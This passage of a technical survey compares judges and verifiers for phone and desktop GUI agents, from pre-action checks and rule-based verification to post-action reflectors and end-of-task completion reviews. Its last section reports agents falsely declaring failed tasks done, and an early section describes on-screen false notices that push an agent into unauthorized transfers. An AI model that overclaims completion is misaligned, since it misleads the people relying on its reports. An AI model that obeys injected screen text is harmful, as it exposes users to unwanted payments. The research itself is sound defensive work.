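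MobileGrail, a judge with about 2 billion parameters that runs on the phone itself, keeps a short written record of what the user has authorized. Instructions that appear on the screen go into a separate part of the record, so a false notice can't pass for a request from the user. The judge decides whether an action would itself break the user's instructions and whether to block it. Blocking is acceptable from the first action that the request no longer explains (step 6 in this example) and necessary at the action that makes the transfer final. In training, the judge gains two points for blocking that final action and loses two for allowing it. From step 6 until the final action, neither choice affects its score, and outside this window it loses a point for blocking. To get reliable labels, Zhang and colleagues built or adapted 32 apps whose internal records show which step caused the harm.

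The first test of the judge used 210 harmful runs, each paired with a harmless run containing the same operations. With only a prompt and no training, the judge stopped 64.5% of the violations, but its rate of premature intervention was 58.6%. After training, it stopped 76.2% of the violations, and its rate of premature intervention fell to 5.2%. In a separate test of 110 tasks that contained attacks, adding the judge reduced fully successful attacks from 13 to 3 and raised completed tasks from 48 to 58. The trained judge still missed nearly a quarter of the violations in the first test, so it reduces the risk of a wrong payment but doesn't remove it.

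Each check took a median of 4.7 seconds on a recent phone chip, compared with 5.1 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the cloud. On the phone, checking 16 actions adds about 75 seconds, which is one reason some designs check only before risky actions. AndroidWorld doesn't measure the harm such actions can cause, so the success rates below leave out what may be the main benefit of checking an action before it is carried out.

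### How researchers train a judge

GUI-Critic-R1, OS-Oracle and HiViG are based on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on examples of right and wrong actions. Public datasets contain many recordings of completed phone tasks, so right actions are easy to collect. Wrong actions are harder to find, and the three teams obtained them differently.

Wanyan and colleagues had a small model propose actions for recorded screens and kept the proposals that failed a rule-based comparison with the recording as examples of wrong actions. They dropped every sample on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label, which left about 11,000. About 6,000 of these also include reasoning written by a larger model, which judged each action without knowing the answer. The researchers kept only the reasoning that led to the right verdict and suggestion. When they used random wrong actions instead of the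 small model's mistakes, the judge's accuracy on new instructions fell from 69% to 50%.

Wu and colleagues constructed errors from correct recordings and collected about 310,000 samples, 58% of them from phones. They covered four common failures: missing a small change on the screen (and so tapping twice, for example), not going back from a wrong page, stopping too early or too late, and choosing the wrong element. Lee, Khan and colleagues used 32,000 samples for HiViG. Half were wrong, with 12 kinds of error. They based their descriptions of what a right action does on the actual next screenshot. When a model guessed the outcome instead, the agent's success rate on a set of web tasks fell from 25.3% to 20.8%. Learning from the real outcomes of actions therefore seems to help a judge that later has to predict them.

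GUI-Critic-R1 and OS-Oracle then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better ones more likely. For each case, GUI-Critic-R1 writes six answers, and each receives a reward:

$$r = 0.8\,r_{\text{verdict}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{suggestion}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}$$

The reward has three parts, which are for a correct verdict, a suggestion that matches the recorded action, and the required format. Training favors those of the six answers whose reward is above the group's average. Without the reward for suggestions, the share of correct suggestions fell from 52% to 48%.

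OS-Oracle's training includes a reward for verdicts that match the model's reasoning, because the two sometimes conflicted. In one case, a version trained without this reward explained at length why tapping *Get started* was wrong, then accepted the tap. The reward raised the share of consistent answers from 90.5% to 99.6%, with almost no change in accuracy.

Besides judging actions, HiViG's model compares the screens before and after each action and updates a short history of what the agent has achieved. The backbone model reads this history before choosing its next action.

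### What the trained judges gained

| Judge | Agent's backbone model | Test | Success without judge | Success with judge | Approximate gain in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Critic-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | AndroidWorld | 22.4% | 27.6% | 6 of 116 |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | GPT-4o | AndroidWorld | 23.9% | 29.4% | 6 of 116 |
| OS-Oracle | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AndroidWorld | 31.6% | 33.6% | 2 of 116 |
| OS-Oracle | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | AndroidWorld | 22.4% | 31.9% | 11 of 116 |
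| HiViG | Qwen3-VL-32B | AndroidLab | 44.2% | 51.5% | 10 of 138 |
| HiViG | Gemini-3-Flash | AndroidLab | 58.0% | 61.6% | 5 of 138 |

All six differences are positive, but most are small, and each team tested its own judge. HiViG's result with Qwen is the best supported. Over three runs, the Qwen agent averaged 51.9% with HiViG and 44.4% without it, and individual runs varied by only about a point. GUI-Critic-R1 also has some outside support. In the same test, it raised the Qwen agent's score to 49.0%, but it lowered the score of the stronger Gemini agent.

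The comparison between OS-Oracle and GUI-Critic-R1 needs more caution. For the Qwen2.5-VL-72B agent, Wu and colleagues list 29.4% with GUI-Critic-R1 as the judge and 24.0% with GPT-4o. Wanyan and colleagues had published the same figures for an agent running on GPT-4o, and had reported 27.6% and 22.4% for the Qwen agent. The later table therefore probably reuses the earlier paper's numbers for a different agent, in which case they neither replicate the earlier result nor allow a fair comparison with OS-Oracle.

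OS-Oracle helped Qwen far more than UI-TARS, a model specialized in operating screens. Wu and colleagues attribute this to UI-TARS's limited ability to follow instructions, which they say often kept it from using the judge's feedback to choose a better action. As judges, GPT-4o and GUI-Critic-R1 slightly lowered UI-TARS's score.

HiViG's gain is only partly due to judging. It also uses a history, which comes from comparing screens after each action. Lee, Khan and colleagues tested the two components separately on the web tasks. With Gemini-3-Flash, the success rate was 30.0% with neither, 35.1% with the judge alone, 42.9% with the history alone and 45.5% with both, so the history contributed more than the judge. The phone results have no such breakdown, so it's unclear how much of the five-task gain would remain without the history.

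Only the HiViG paper reports the time needed. On web tasks with Qwen as the agent, a step took 8.2 seconds without help, 11.5 with the history alone, 15.2 with the judge alone and 17.4 with the full system. GUI-Critic-R1 took 14.8 seconds per step on the same machines. These machines used data-center processors, so the times are a poor guide to how long a judge would take on a phone.

Wanyan and colleagues compared the number of steps in tasks that had the same outcome with and without the judge. The Qwen agent needed fewer steps in 31.8% of these tasks with GUI-Critic-R1, and in 18.3% when GPT-4o judged after the action. They don't report how many tasks needed more steps, or how much time or money the judge added or saved.

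### Different kinds of mistakes

The judges' accuracy on single actions doesn't explain these results well. On the phone actions that Wu and colleagues collected, GUI-Critic-R1 was 59% accurate and HiViG's judge 57%, both below GPT-4o without extra training, at 63%. But the two judges made different kinds of errors. Their two error rates can be estimated from the published scores by assuming that half of the actions were right, as the test intends. HiViG's false-alarm rate is instead the reported figure for phones, websites and desktops combined. The last column applies the break-even condition, assuming that second attempts succeed 70% of the time.

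| Judge | False alarms | Errors caught | Helps agents below this accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 26% | 52% | 82% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 30% | 68% | 84% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 19% | 37% | 82% |
| OS-Oracle | 16% | 57% | 90% |
| HiViG | 2% | 15% | 95% |

HiViG's judge misses most errors but rarely rejects a correct action. This is consistent with its results with Gemini-3-Flash, whose performance got worse with the other judges. As a judge, GPT-5 catches more than four times as many errors but rejects nearly a third of correct actions, which would seriously hurt a good agent.

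GUI-Critic-R1 did better than the table predicts. If each task takes 13 steps, an agent that completes 22.4% of its tasks is about 89% accurate per step, so this judge should have made it worse. For the judge to help, about 81% of second attempts would have to succeed. Its suggestions may explain some of the better result, since the agent gets a specific alternative after each rejection. The average also mixes easy and hard steps, and the judge may do better on the errors that decide whether a task succeeds.

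### Replacing the judge with rules

In VeriSafe Agent, by Lee, Im and colleagues, a language model translates the user's instruction into logical rules once, at the start. An ordinary program then checks each action against those rules.

In their example, the user wants a table at restaurant R before 7 p.m., and wants the agent to do nothing if the restaurant has no table. In slightly shortened form, the rules are:

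$$R_1:\ \text{name}=R \,\wedge\, \text{date}=\text{today} \,\wedge\, \text{time}<19{:}00 \,\wedge\, \text{available} \rightarrow \text{Reserve}$$

$$R_2:\ \text{Reserve} \,\wedge\, \text{success} \rightarrow \text{Done}$$

$$R_3:\ \text{name}=R \,\wedge\, \text{date}=\text{today} \,\wedge\, \text{time}<19{:}00 \,\wedge\, \text{not available} \rightarrow \text{Done}$$

The sign $\wedge$ means "and", and the arrow points to what the agent may do once all the conditions hold. At first every value is undefined, so no condition holds. If the agent selects restaurant S, which is the wrong name, the program warns it before the app responds. If the agent insists, the program lets the action through, because a wrong value can be a normal intermediate step. For example, an agent buying three apples has to pass through quantities of one and two.

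The agent then selects restaurant R and 8 p.m., and taps *Reserve*. This action is critical, so the program checks every condition in $R_1$. The time does not meet its condition, so the program blocks the tap every time the agent tries it. The agent changes the time to 6 p.m., the app shows a free table, and the reservation goes ahead. Once the app confirms it, $R_2$ ends the task. If the restaurant is full, $R_3$ ends the task without a reservation.

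This avoids most of the prediction problem because the app's developers add a few lines of code that report what a button will change before the button's normal code runs. When the result depends on a server, as with the confirmation in $R_2$, the code reports it afterward.

However, any mistake in translating the instruction carries over into the rules. $R_3$ ends the task as soon as one time before seven is full, even if another is free. The translation also added "today", which wasn't in the instruction. To catch such errors, a second model turns the rules back into ordinary language and a third compares the result with the instruction. The strict check also depends on the agent to mark which actions are critical. If the agent fails to mark a payment, the strict check never runs, and the agent gets a warning that it can ignore.

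### The test of VeriSafe Agent

Lee, Im and colleagues tested the accuracy of VeriSafe Agent and competing judges on 300 instructions in 18 apps, using GPT-4o for the translation and for the judges. Half of the instructions matched a recorded run. In the other half, the researchers changed a detail, such as "top-selling" books to "newly released" ones, so that the run no longer matched. VeriSafe Agent classified 94.3% to 98.3% correctly, depending on the version. The better version rejected 2.7% of the correct runs and accepted 0.7% of the wrong ones.

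On the harder instructions, which averaged 19 steps, the model that judged before each action raised false alarms on 60% of the correct runs. Small error rates add up over a task that long. If one rejected step was enough to flag a run, a false-alarm rate of just under 5% per step would produce the same result. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts didn't bring the model judges up to VeriSafe Agent's level. Lee, Im and colleagues explain that these judges vary little between attempts, so a vote mostly repeats their mistakes.

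The researchers then gave 25 hard tasks to M3A, AndroidWorld's standard agent, running on GPT-4o. Without feedback it completed 10. They ran the tasks again with each kind of check and counted how many of the 15 failures turned into successes:

| Feedback | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Model judge before the action | 0 of 15 |
| Model judge after the action | 0 of 15 |
| VeriSafe Agent, translating from scratch | 9 of 15 |
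| VeriSafe Agent, with stored conditions for the task | 13 of 15 |

The model judges often gave misleading advice. Sometimes a judge rejected an action and then accepted it when the agent proposed it again. Judging every action also took about as much money and time as running the agent. VeriSafe Agent's extra cost hardly grew with the length of the task because it needs language models mainly for the initial translation.

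The gap between 0 and 9 repairs is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that rules are better than judges in general. A judge that repairs 18% of failures on average would repair none of 15 about one time in twenty. The agent and both model judges also ran on GPT-4o, which is now old, so they probably missed many of the same mistakes.

VeriSafe Agent also had better information than the model judges. The researchers couldn't change the code of commercial apps, so they labeled the screens by hand with the values and changes that developers would otherwise have supplied. The labels gave the program the exact time the agent had selected, while the model judges had to infer it from the screen. Ordinary phone agents don't have such labels. The version with 13 repairs also started with a list of the conditions relevant to the task, so 9 is the better estimate for a new task.

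VeriSafe Agent guides the agent as well as checking it. Whatever its verdict, it gives the agent a list of the conditions it has met and those that remain. In one task, the agent kept switching its upvote on a comment on and off because it failed to detect that it had already voted. The list of completed conditions solved the problem. This guidance resembles HiViG's history, which helped more than its judging did. The study didn't test the guidance without blocking, so it's unknown how much the checks themselves contribute.

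### Why training made a difference

The prompted judges' failure on those 25 tasks is consistent with their results on AndroidWorld. When GPT-4o judged actions before they were carried out, the success rate of one of Wanyan and colleagues' agents stayed at 22.4% and the other's rose from 23.9% to 24.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model not trained as a judge, lowered the second agent's rate to 16.9%. GUI-Critic-R1, which is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raised it to 29.4%, so the gain came from its training rather than its size.

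Training improves a judge partly by teaching it to catch details that decide whether the task succeeds. In a calendar task from AndroidWorld, the agent had to create an event at 5 p.m. but had selected 6 p.m. and was about to tap *OK*. GPT-4o accepted the tap because a time was selected and *OK* was the natural next step, while OS-Oracle flagged the wrong time. The HiViG team's experiments suggest that the position of the tap matters too. When the team trained the judge without the mark that shows where the tap will land, the agent's success on AndroidLab fell from 51.5% to 46.4%, which erased most of the gain.

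Trained judges may also suggest better actions. On new instructions, 52% of GUI-Critic-R1's suggestions matched the recorded action, compared with 41% of GPT-4o's. In unfamiliar apps, GUI-Critic-R1's verdicts were slightly less accurate than GPT-4o's (59% against 62%), but its suggestions matched more often (47% against 33%). About half of GUI-Critic-R1's suggestions didn't match, although some of those may have been valid alternatives.

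The tests also differed in ways that favored the trained judges. The 15 failures were long tasks the agent had already failed once, while AndroidWorld includes many shorter tasks where a single correction can be enough. The agents that improved on AndroidWorld also completed only 22% to 32% of the tasks without a judge. Ying and colleagues note that current agents have self-reported success rates of around 90%, which leaves far fewer failures for a judge to correct.

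## Does judging an action after it is carried out help?

After an action is carried out, a judge can examine the result instead of predicting it. This helps agents that would otherwise never compare the screens before and after the action, but a judge that often mistakes success for failure can make a strong agent worse. The benefit also depends heavily on what the agent does next, because it may still be unable to find the right place to tap after the judge reports a failed tap.

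### From two screens to a verdict

*Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to add an item to a shopping cart. The agent taps just outside the "Add to Cart" button, so nothing happens. Without a check, it keeps tapping the same point, and the task fails after ten attempts. With a check, it expects a confirmation, finds the product page unchanged and concludes that the tap did not register. It then taps 20 pixels higher, and the item goes into the cart.

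The judge compares the screens before and after the action to see whether it had the effect the agent intended. It usually has fewer possible verdicts than Coati's five. If nothing has changed, the agent tries again, ideally in a different way. If the tap opened the wrong page, the agent goes back or finds a way to continue from that page.

Many failures seem to involve actions that have no effect. Zhang, Xue and colleagues cite a 2026 test with 1,265 task runs, in which timeouts after repeated ineffective actions accounted for 72.3% of all failures.

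Comparing the screens before and after an action takes less knowledge of the app than predicting the second screen, since the judge doesn't have to know in advance what an unfamiliar icon does. But the verdict comes too late to stop a payment. The judge also usually checks only whether the action did what the agent intended, so it misses the error if the agent meant to open the wrong chat and did. Some effects never appear on the screen. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of desktop agents, points out that an action can alter a configuration file while the screenshot stays the same. Returning to an earlier screen therefore doesn't always undo the action's effects.

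### MobileUse and its three judges

*MobileUse* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what such checks add. Its agent runs on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and has an Operator role that chooses the actions and a Progressor role that keeps a written summary of progress. Three judges, which the paper calls reflectors, check the work at different scales.

The Action Reflector checks single actions. A program first marks the regions of the new screenshot that differ from the old one, and the judge then decides whether the action had its intended effect. If it did not, the judge describes the error and its possible causes. In one case, the agent typed a file name into a field that already contained a default name. The judge detected the error, and the agent cleared the field and typed the name again.

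Most actions are right, so Li and colleagues run this judge only when the Operator seems unsure. They measure confidence from the tokens that name the type of action, such as a click or a swipe:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(w_i)$$

Here $p(w_i)$ is the probability the model gave to token $w_i$, and $k$ is the number of tokens, usually one or two. The judge runs only if $\hat{c}$ is at or below a threshold. A threshold of −0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 99%, and −0.001 to 99.9%. The rule measures confidence in the type of action but not in its target, so the judge may not run when an agent is highly confident that it should tap but picks the wrong button.

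The Trajectory Reflector checks the last three to five actions together with the progress summary. It runs when the agent repeats an action, the same screen keeps coming back, or the Action Reflector has reported several errors. In one run, the on-screen keyboard blocked a text field, and the agent kept making the same useless tap. The reflector detected the loop, and the agent swiped up to find the field.

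The Global Reflector is a completion check that reviews the list of actions and the last few screenshots.

### What each level added

Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured the success rate on AndroidWorld:

| Version | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reflectors | 65.6% | 41.1% | 13.7% | 49.5% | |
| Action Reflector added | 71.2% | 45.1% | not given | 55.2% | +5.7 |
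| Trajectory Reflector added | 71.5% | 46.7% | 24.7% | 56.1% | +0.9 |
| Global Reflector added | 70.5% | 52.8% | 31.6% | 58.6% | +2.5 |
| Confidence rule added | 78.7% | 50.0% | 29.0% | 61.6% | +3.0 |

The Action Reflector brought the largest gain, between six and seven tasks. The Trajectory Reflector added about one task and the Global Reflector about three. These figures depend on the order in which the reflectors were added, since the later ones could fix only the errors that the earlier ones had left. Another component, which explores the apps before the tasks begin, brought the success rate to 62.9%.

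In the last row, the agent did better when the judge ran less often. The percentages imply five more successes on easy tasks, one fewer on medium tasks and slightly fewer on hard ones. The break-even condition predicts this, since the agent is usually right on easy tasks. Li and colleagues show a case in which the judge wrongly criticized an action and the agent made a real mistake in response.

The agent made fewer calls and completed more tasks with a threshold of −0.001 than with a check after every action. With a threshold of −0.01, it skipped more than 85% of the Action Reflector's calls, and the success rate fell by less than 1.5 points. Most of the benefit evidently came from a few checks.

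With reflectors, the agent completed 18 of the 59 tasks it had failed without them, and failed about 4 of the 57 it had completed. Chance alone would rarely produce a split this uneven, but repeated runs would give a better estimate, particularly for the smaller differences in the table.

The reflectors need a capable model. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, MobileUse completed only 21.6% of the tasks. Li and colleagues describe the reflectors as almost useless with this model because it could not follow instructions well enough.

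In the VeriSafe study, by contrast, judging actions after they were carried out repaired none of 15 failed tasks. One reason may be that the study's agent, M3A, already compares the screens after every action. MobileUse without its reflectors never makes this comparison, because its Operator gets only the current screenshot and its Progressor works from the written record.

### A small judge trained on screen changes

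MobileUse relies on a large general model to reason about each screen change. In *StepReflect*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model only to judge screen changes. They renamed this model Q-Reflector in August 2026.

Guo and colleagues collected 882 steps from agents' runs in 40 apps. GPT-5.2 judged whether each step had its intended effect, and the researchers corrected its verdicts by hand. They trained a small model first on these labels, then on longer explanations by GPT-5.2, and finally with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model lost 2.5 points for rejecting a step that had worked, which they consider the more serious error, and 2.0 points for accepting one that had not.

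For each step, the judge receives both screenshots, a description of each screen, the action and its purpose, and up to five earlier steps toward the same subgoal. It also receives conditions that should hold before and after the action. It answers yes or no with a short reason, and the whole reply is about 93 tokens.

The test consisted of 1,082 steps from AndroidWorld, and all models received the same information. The last column applies the break-even condition, again assuming that 70% of second attempts succeed.

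| Judge | Accuracy | False alarms | Errors caught | Helps agents below this accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 66.2% | 48% | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 70.3% | 49% | 95% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 73.1% | 33% | 81% | 85% |
| StepReflect, shorter training | 82.9% | 17% | 83% | 92% |
| StepReflect | 82.2% | 13% | 76% | 93% |
| StepReflect, without the conditions | 77.9% | 33% | 92% | 87% |

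GPT-5.2 caught nearly every error but also rejected about half of the actions that had worked, so seeing the result doesn't by itself make a judge reliable. It does seem to help a trained judge. OS-Oracle, which judges before the action, had an estimated false-alarm rate of 16%, similar to that of the trained judge that saw the result, but caught only 57% of errors. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different steps.

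Without the conditions that tell the judge what to expect, its false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 33% (last row). If the judge isn't told that a tap was supposed to open only a menu, it may well flag the tap as a failure because the task is no further along.

Guo and colleagues then ran the judge with four agents. On 36 medium-difficulty AndroidWorld tasks, they replaced the checks built into M3A and Agent-SAMA, which has its own reflection agent. On MobileWorld, a newer test of phone agents, they added a judge to two agents that had none. The costs are the total charges for outside models over all tasks and exclude the hardware that ran StepReflect.

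| Agent | Tasks | Completed, no judge | Completed, GPT-5.2 | Completed, StepReflect | Cost, GPT-5.2 | Cost, StepReflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 36 | not tested | 14 | 16 | $30.00 | $22.80 |
| Agent-SAMA | 36 | not tested | 21 | 20 | $46.00 | $37.50 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 117 | 25 | 30 | 35 | $3.16 | $0 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 117 | 48 | 40 | 49 | $22.21 | $14.60 |

The weaker MobileWorld agent completed five more tasks with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and the stronger agent completed eight fewer. With StepReflect, the weaker agent completed ten more and the stronger agent one more. When the agent ran on Seed-2.0-Pro, GPT-5.2 rejected 19.3% of steps and StepReflect 11.3%, and 42 runs ended early under GPT-5.2, compared with 19 under StepReflect. GPT-5.2 often flagged an action as not matching the agent's stated plan, even when the screen had changed as it should.

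On AndroidWorld, the two judges were within two tasks of each other, too close to tell apart from a single run. The version with shorter training did worse, with 12 tasks for M3A and 18 for Agent-SAMA, although it was slightly more accurate on single steps. Its extra false alarms may be the reason. The cost saving is more certain. For M3A, replacing GPT-5.2's summaries cut charges by 24%, or about 20 cents per task.

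The four agents did not supply the expected conditions, so StepReflect had less information in live use than in the test of single steps. Q-Reflector works with generated conditions, which are used only within the judge. In one example, the agent has to set the screen brightness to its minimum, and its scroll through the settings has no effect. The condition is that the list should advance, so the judge reports an unchanged screen and advises against using the same coordinates again. The agent then drags the list another way, and the entry *Display* appears. The judge accepts this step, although the brightness has not changed, because *Display* contains the brightness controls. Without the judge, the agent also finished the task, but it repeated itself for a while first.

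### Checking the last action in the next reply

A separate judge needs its own call after every action it checks. VeriGUI, an agent built by Zhang, Xue and colleagues, avoids this extra call. It has to look at the new screen anyway, so it judges its last action in the same reply that chooses the next one. Each reply contains reasoning, a verdict on the previous action, the next action and a prediction of what that action will do. In its next reply, the agent judges the action against that prediction.

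The verdict is either success or no change. Zhang, Xue and colleagues trained the model on recorded runs, and in 30% of the examples they paired the old screen with a history that listed the action as already taken. The model had to detect that nothing had happened and correct itself. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the penalty was 2 points for accepting a failed action and 0.5 for rejecting a successful one, which is the opposite of StepReflect's priority. This weighting may suit errors that leave the screen unchanged, because a model can recognize them with little risk of a false alarm.

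VeriGUI's 7-billion-parameter version completed 25.1% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 14.9% for the model it started from. The 3-billion-parameter version completed 12.6%, up from 6.1%. Training also taught both models to choose better actions, so the self-check accounts for only part of the gain.

The check makes each step slower because the model writes more. In 50 recorded runs, the larger version of the model wrote 117 tokens per step with the check and 82 without it, and the time per step rose from 1.3 to 2.4 seconds. It needed fewer steps with the check, so the time for a whole run rose proportionally less, from 11.3 to 14.6 seconds, and the total number of tokens fell slightly.

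VeriGUI's training covers only failures that leave the screen unchanged, which excludes errors such as opening the wrong page, where the agent has to navigate back.

### Training an agent to go back

In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent for that case too. They divided error recovery into three skills: recognizing that an action failed, undoing it, and making a better attempt. They also found that ordinary training can destroy an agent's ability to recognize a failed action.

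Their test showed a model two successive screens and a purpose, and asked whether the action had achieved it. Before any training on screens, the model recognized 51% of the failures. After the usual training on reading screens and locating buttons, it recognized only 22% and called nearly everything a success. When the training also included exercises in the three skills, it recognized 94% of the failures, but it also rejected 18% of the successes. VeriGUI's smaller version showed a similar weakness. After training on successful runs alone, it recovered from 30% of failed actions instead of 35%.

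Recordings of successful runs contain no mistakes for an agent to learn from, so Wu, Ma and colleagues created examples of them. In some, they rewrote the goal so that a recorded action became a plausible error, and in others they inserted an action that had no effect. The agent then practiced on live phone tasks, and another model explained its errors.

On the harder tasks in the paper's own environment, the agent completed 14.6% without examples of mistakes, 23.6% with them, and 34.7% after it was given explanations of the errors it made in practice. Those explanations covered both how to recover and what the agent should have done instead, so the last gain isn't due to recovery alone. On AndroidWorld, the finished agent reached 34.5%, slightly above the 33.0% of UI-TARS-7B, a comparable model.

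### Can a self-check replace a separate judge?

A self-check, like any judge that runs on the agent's model, tends to repeat the agent's mistakes, but MobileUse shows that such a judge can still help. Its reflectors ran on the same model as its Operator, without special training, and repaired 18 tasks. However, they ran in separate calls, each with its own instructions and evidence.

A trained self-check can match a large model on simple errors. In the two-screen test, the agent model of Wu, Ma and colleagues was 87.6% accurate, close to GPT-4o at 86.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 88.2%. But the failures in that test were screen changes paired with the purpose of a different action, which makes them easier to spot than most real mistakes. On the AndroidWorld steps of Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o was only 66.2% accurate, and it is less certain how well an agent's own check would do on such steps.

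Asking an agent to reason more before it acts is not a dependable substitute for judging the action afterwards. Lim and colleagues restarted agents just after an error, with explicit reasoning switched on or off. On their larger set of cases, reasoning lowered Gemini Flash 3.0's success rate from 46.8% to 39.7% but raised GPT-5.6 Terra's from 32.1% to 42.6%. They attribute the difference to training, since the models that improved had learned to reason while operating screens.

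For a small agent whose errors are mostly taps that don't register, a trained self-check therefore looks like the better choice, because it adds no round trip. A separate judge is more useful when the errors are subtler, or when nobody can retrain the agent, as with most commercial models.

### Detecting an error and recovering from it

A task may still fail after a judge correctly identifies an error. Zhang, Xue and colleagues measured separately how well agents notice errors and how well they correct them. They told agents that they had carried out an action, but showed them an unchanged screen. They then counted how often an agent repeated the failed action, which suggests that it had not noticed the error, and how often it chose the right action instead. The last column gives the same agents' accuracy on ordinary steps.

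| Agent | Repeated the failed action | Chose the right action | Right action on ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% | 23.1% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 15.0% | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 43.3% | 10.7% | 35.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% | 47.7% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 24.3% | 51.1% | 46.6% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% | 51.1% |

GPT-5.1 repeated itself least but recovered in only about a fifth of cases. VeriGUI-3B repeated itself twice as often but also recovered more than twice as often. For most agents, the recovery rate is close to ordinary accuracy, which suggests that finding the right action after a failure is largely the same skill as finding it the first time. GPT-5.1 mainly struggled to hit the right spot on the screen in this test, and knowing that it has missed doesn't improve its aim. The scoring also accepts only the recorded action, so some sensible alternatives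 count as failures.

The same study shows that little of a gain may come from recovering from mistakes. In a simulation, a right action led to the next recorded screen and a wrong one left the screen unchanged. VeriGUI-7B completed 23.5% of the tasks, compared with 10.6% for the model it started from. It completed 16.7% without a mistake, compared with 6.2%. So 10.5 points of the 12.9-point gain came from runs without mistakes, and 2.4 came from more frequent recovery.

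Lim and colleagues provide a similar comparison for complete agent designs. MobileRun, a framework that adds reassessment and replanning to a model, raised Gemini Flash 3.0's success rate after an error from 39.7% to 67.0%. When the agent started just before the error, the rate rose from 41.4% to 69.9%. The gains were similar, with no sign that the framework helped recovery in particular. FinalRun, another framework on the same model, raised the success rate for clean starts from 46.2% to 68.3%, but its rate after an error was only 39.1%.

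Besides flagging an error, a judge could also suggest a good next step. Lim and colleagues compared agents that continued after one right recovery action with agents that continued after a wrong one. The right action made no real difference when the error came in the first three steps of a run, but it added 7.6 points when the error came in steps four to six, and 5.9 points for later errors. Going back helps less the later the error comes, so advice about the next step may be more useful late in a task.

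A model's ability to correct its mistakes also matters. Wu, Ma and colleagues asked models to locate a button and, after each miss, told them where they had gone wrong. With ordinary training, one model's accuracy rose from 83.6% on the first attempt to 84.8% on the third, but three independent guesses would have reached 87.2%, counting a success if any one was right. After the recovery exercises, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.6% with feedback, compared with 87.4% for independent guesses.

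An agent also needs to know which state to return to. Bang and colleagues found that, on desktop tasks an agent had failed, resuming from partway through the run made better use of a small number of retries than starting over. The agents they tested were able to restore an earlier state but rarely did so on their own, and they succeeded more than ten times as often when given a particular state to return to. A poor recovery attempt can also make a run worse. Bu and colleagues describe a desktop agent that tried to click an icon a second time unnecessarily and opened the wrong menu.

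## Is one check at the end of the task enough?

A single completion check catches some false completions, and it raises one phone agent's success rate by 22 points. It doesn't help an agent that gets stuck before the end, and it comes too late to stop a payment that has already gone through. It also misses mistakes that don't show up in the evidence it uses, which is often just the last screen.

### How often agents report unfinished tasks as done

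When an agent that operates a screen fails a task, it usually reports success. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examined 125 failures of a system that runs several such agents in parallel, and the system had reported 111 of them as done. In *VLAA-GUI*, Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that a desktop agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a completion check wrongly declared 105 of 361 tasks done.

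Those 105 false completions make up 29% of all tasks but 95.5% of the failed ones, so a published rate means little without its denominator. Some studies instead report false completions as a share of all declared completions. The step budget also affects the rate, because an agent that runs out of steps never declares the task complete.

Training may be part of the cause. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training rewards apparent completion without reliably distinguishing it from actual completion. The two coincide on easy tasks, but on hard or tedious ones, doing the work takes more effort while claiming to have done it still takes little. The study didn't test this explanation, but it notes that OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its o3 model.

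### What the judge reads and what follows a rejection

VLAA-GUI's check uses more than the task and the last screenshot. It first turns the task into a list of conditions that should be visible on the screen at the end, and the agent can claim completion only when it considers all of them met. A judge, run as a separate model call, then rereads the original instruction in case the list left something out. It accepts the claim only if it sees direct evidence for every condition, including a visible confirmation of any saving or sending.

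In one task, the agent had to turn a barely visible slide number red. It edited one master slide and declared the task done, but the judge replied that the number was still gray and the file unsaved. The agent looked up instructions, found a second master slide and edited that too. When it declared the task done again, the judge rejected the claim because the file was still unsaved. The agent then saved the file, and the judge accepted the result.

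A judge that wrongly rejects an agent's work could make the agent run forever, so some designs limit the number of rejections. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes Minitap, a phone agent whose judge checks each requirement against fresh evidence from the device. If a requirement is unmet, the agent plans again, at most twice per task.

### ScopeAct's final review

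*ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) describes a phone agent whose end check has more to verify. A large model, GPT-6.1 Sol, turns the instruction into an ordered list of subgoals, each with a visible stopping condition and any text the agent must type, such as "307.01" for the amount of an expense. A small, fast model, GPT-6 Luna, then picks actions from a list of possible taps, swipes and text entries that a program compiles for each screen. Luna can't write text or invent actions. When the stopping condition holds, Luna reports the subgoal as done, and the program moves on to the next without consulting the large model.

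The large model runs again in two situations. One is a rescue, when the small model gives up on a subgoal or the program interrupts it because the screen keeps repeating, nothing is changing, or the small model has taken 12 actions. In one run, the small model got stuck on an expense entry, so the large model instructed it to swipe left once and stop without saving.

The other is a review after the small model has worked through the plan, in which the large model compares the result with the original instruction. The large model receives the current screen, its own notes, the text of earlier screens, the action history, and a record of whether each field shows the value the agent typed. To end the task, it must copy at least one piece of evidence from the screen. If something is missing, it assigns more subgoals.

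Zhang ran the agent with and without this review on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, using three sets of task details, for 348 runs each:

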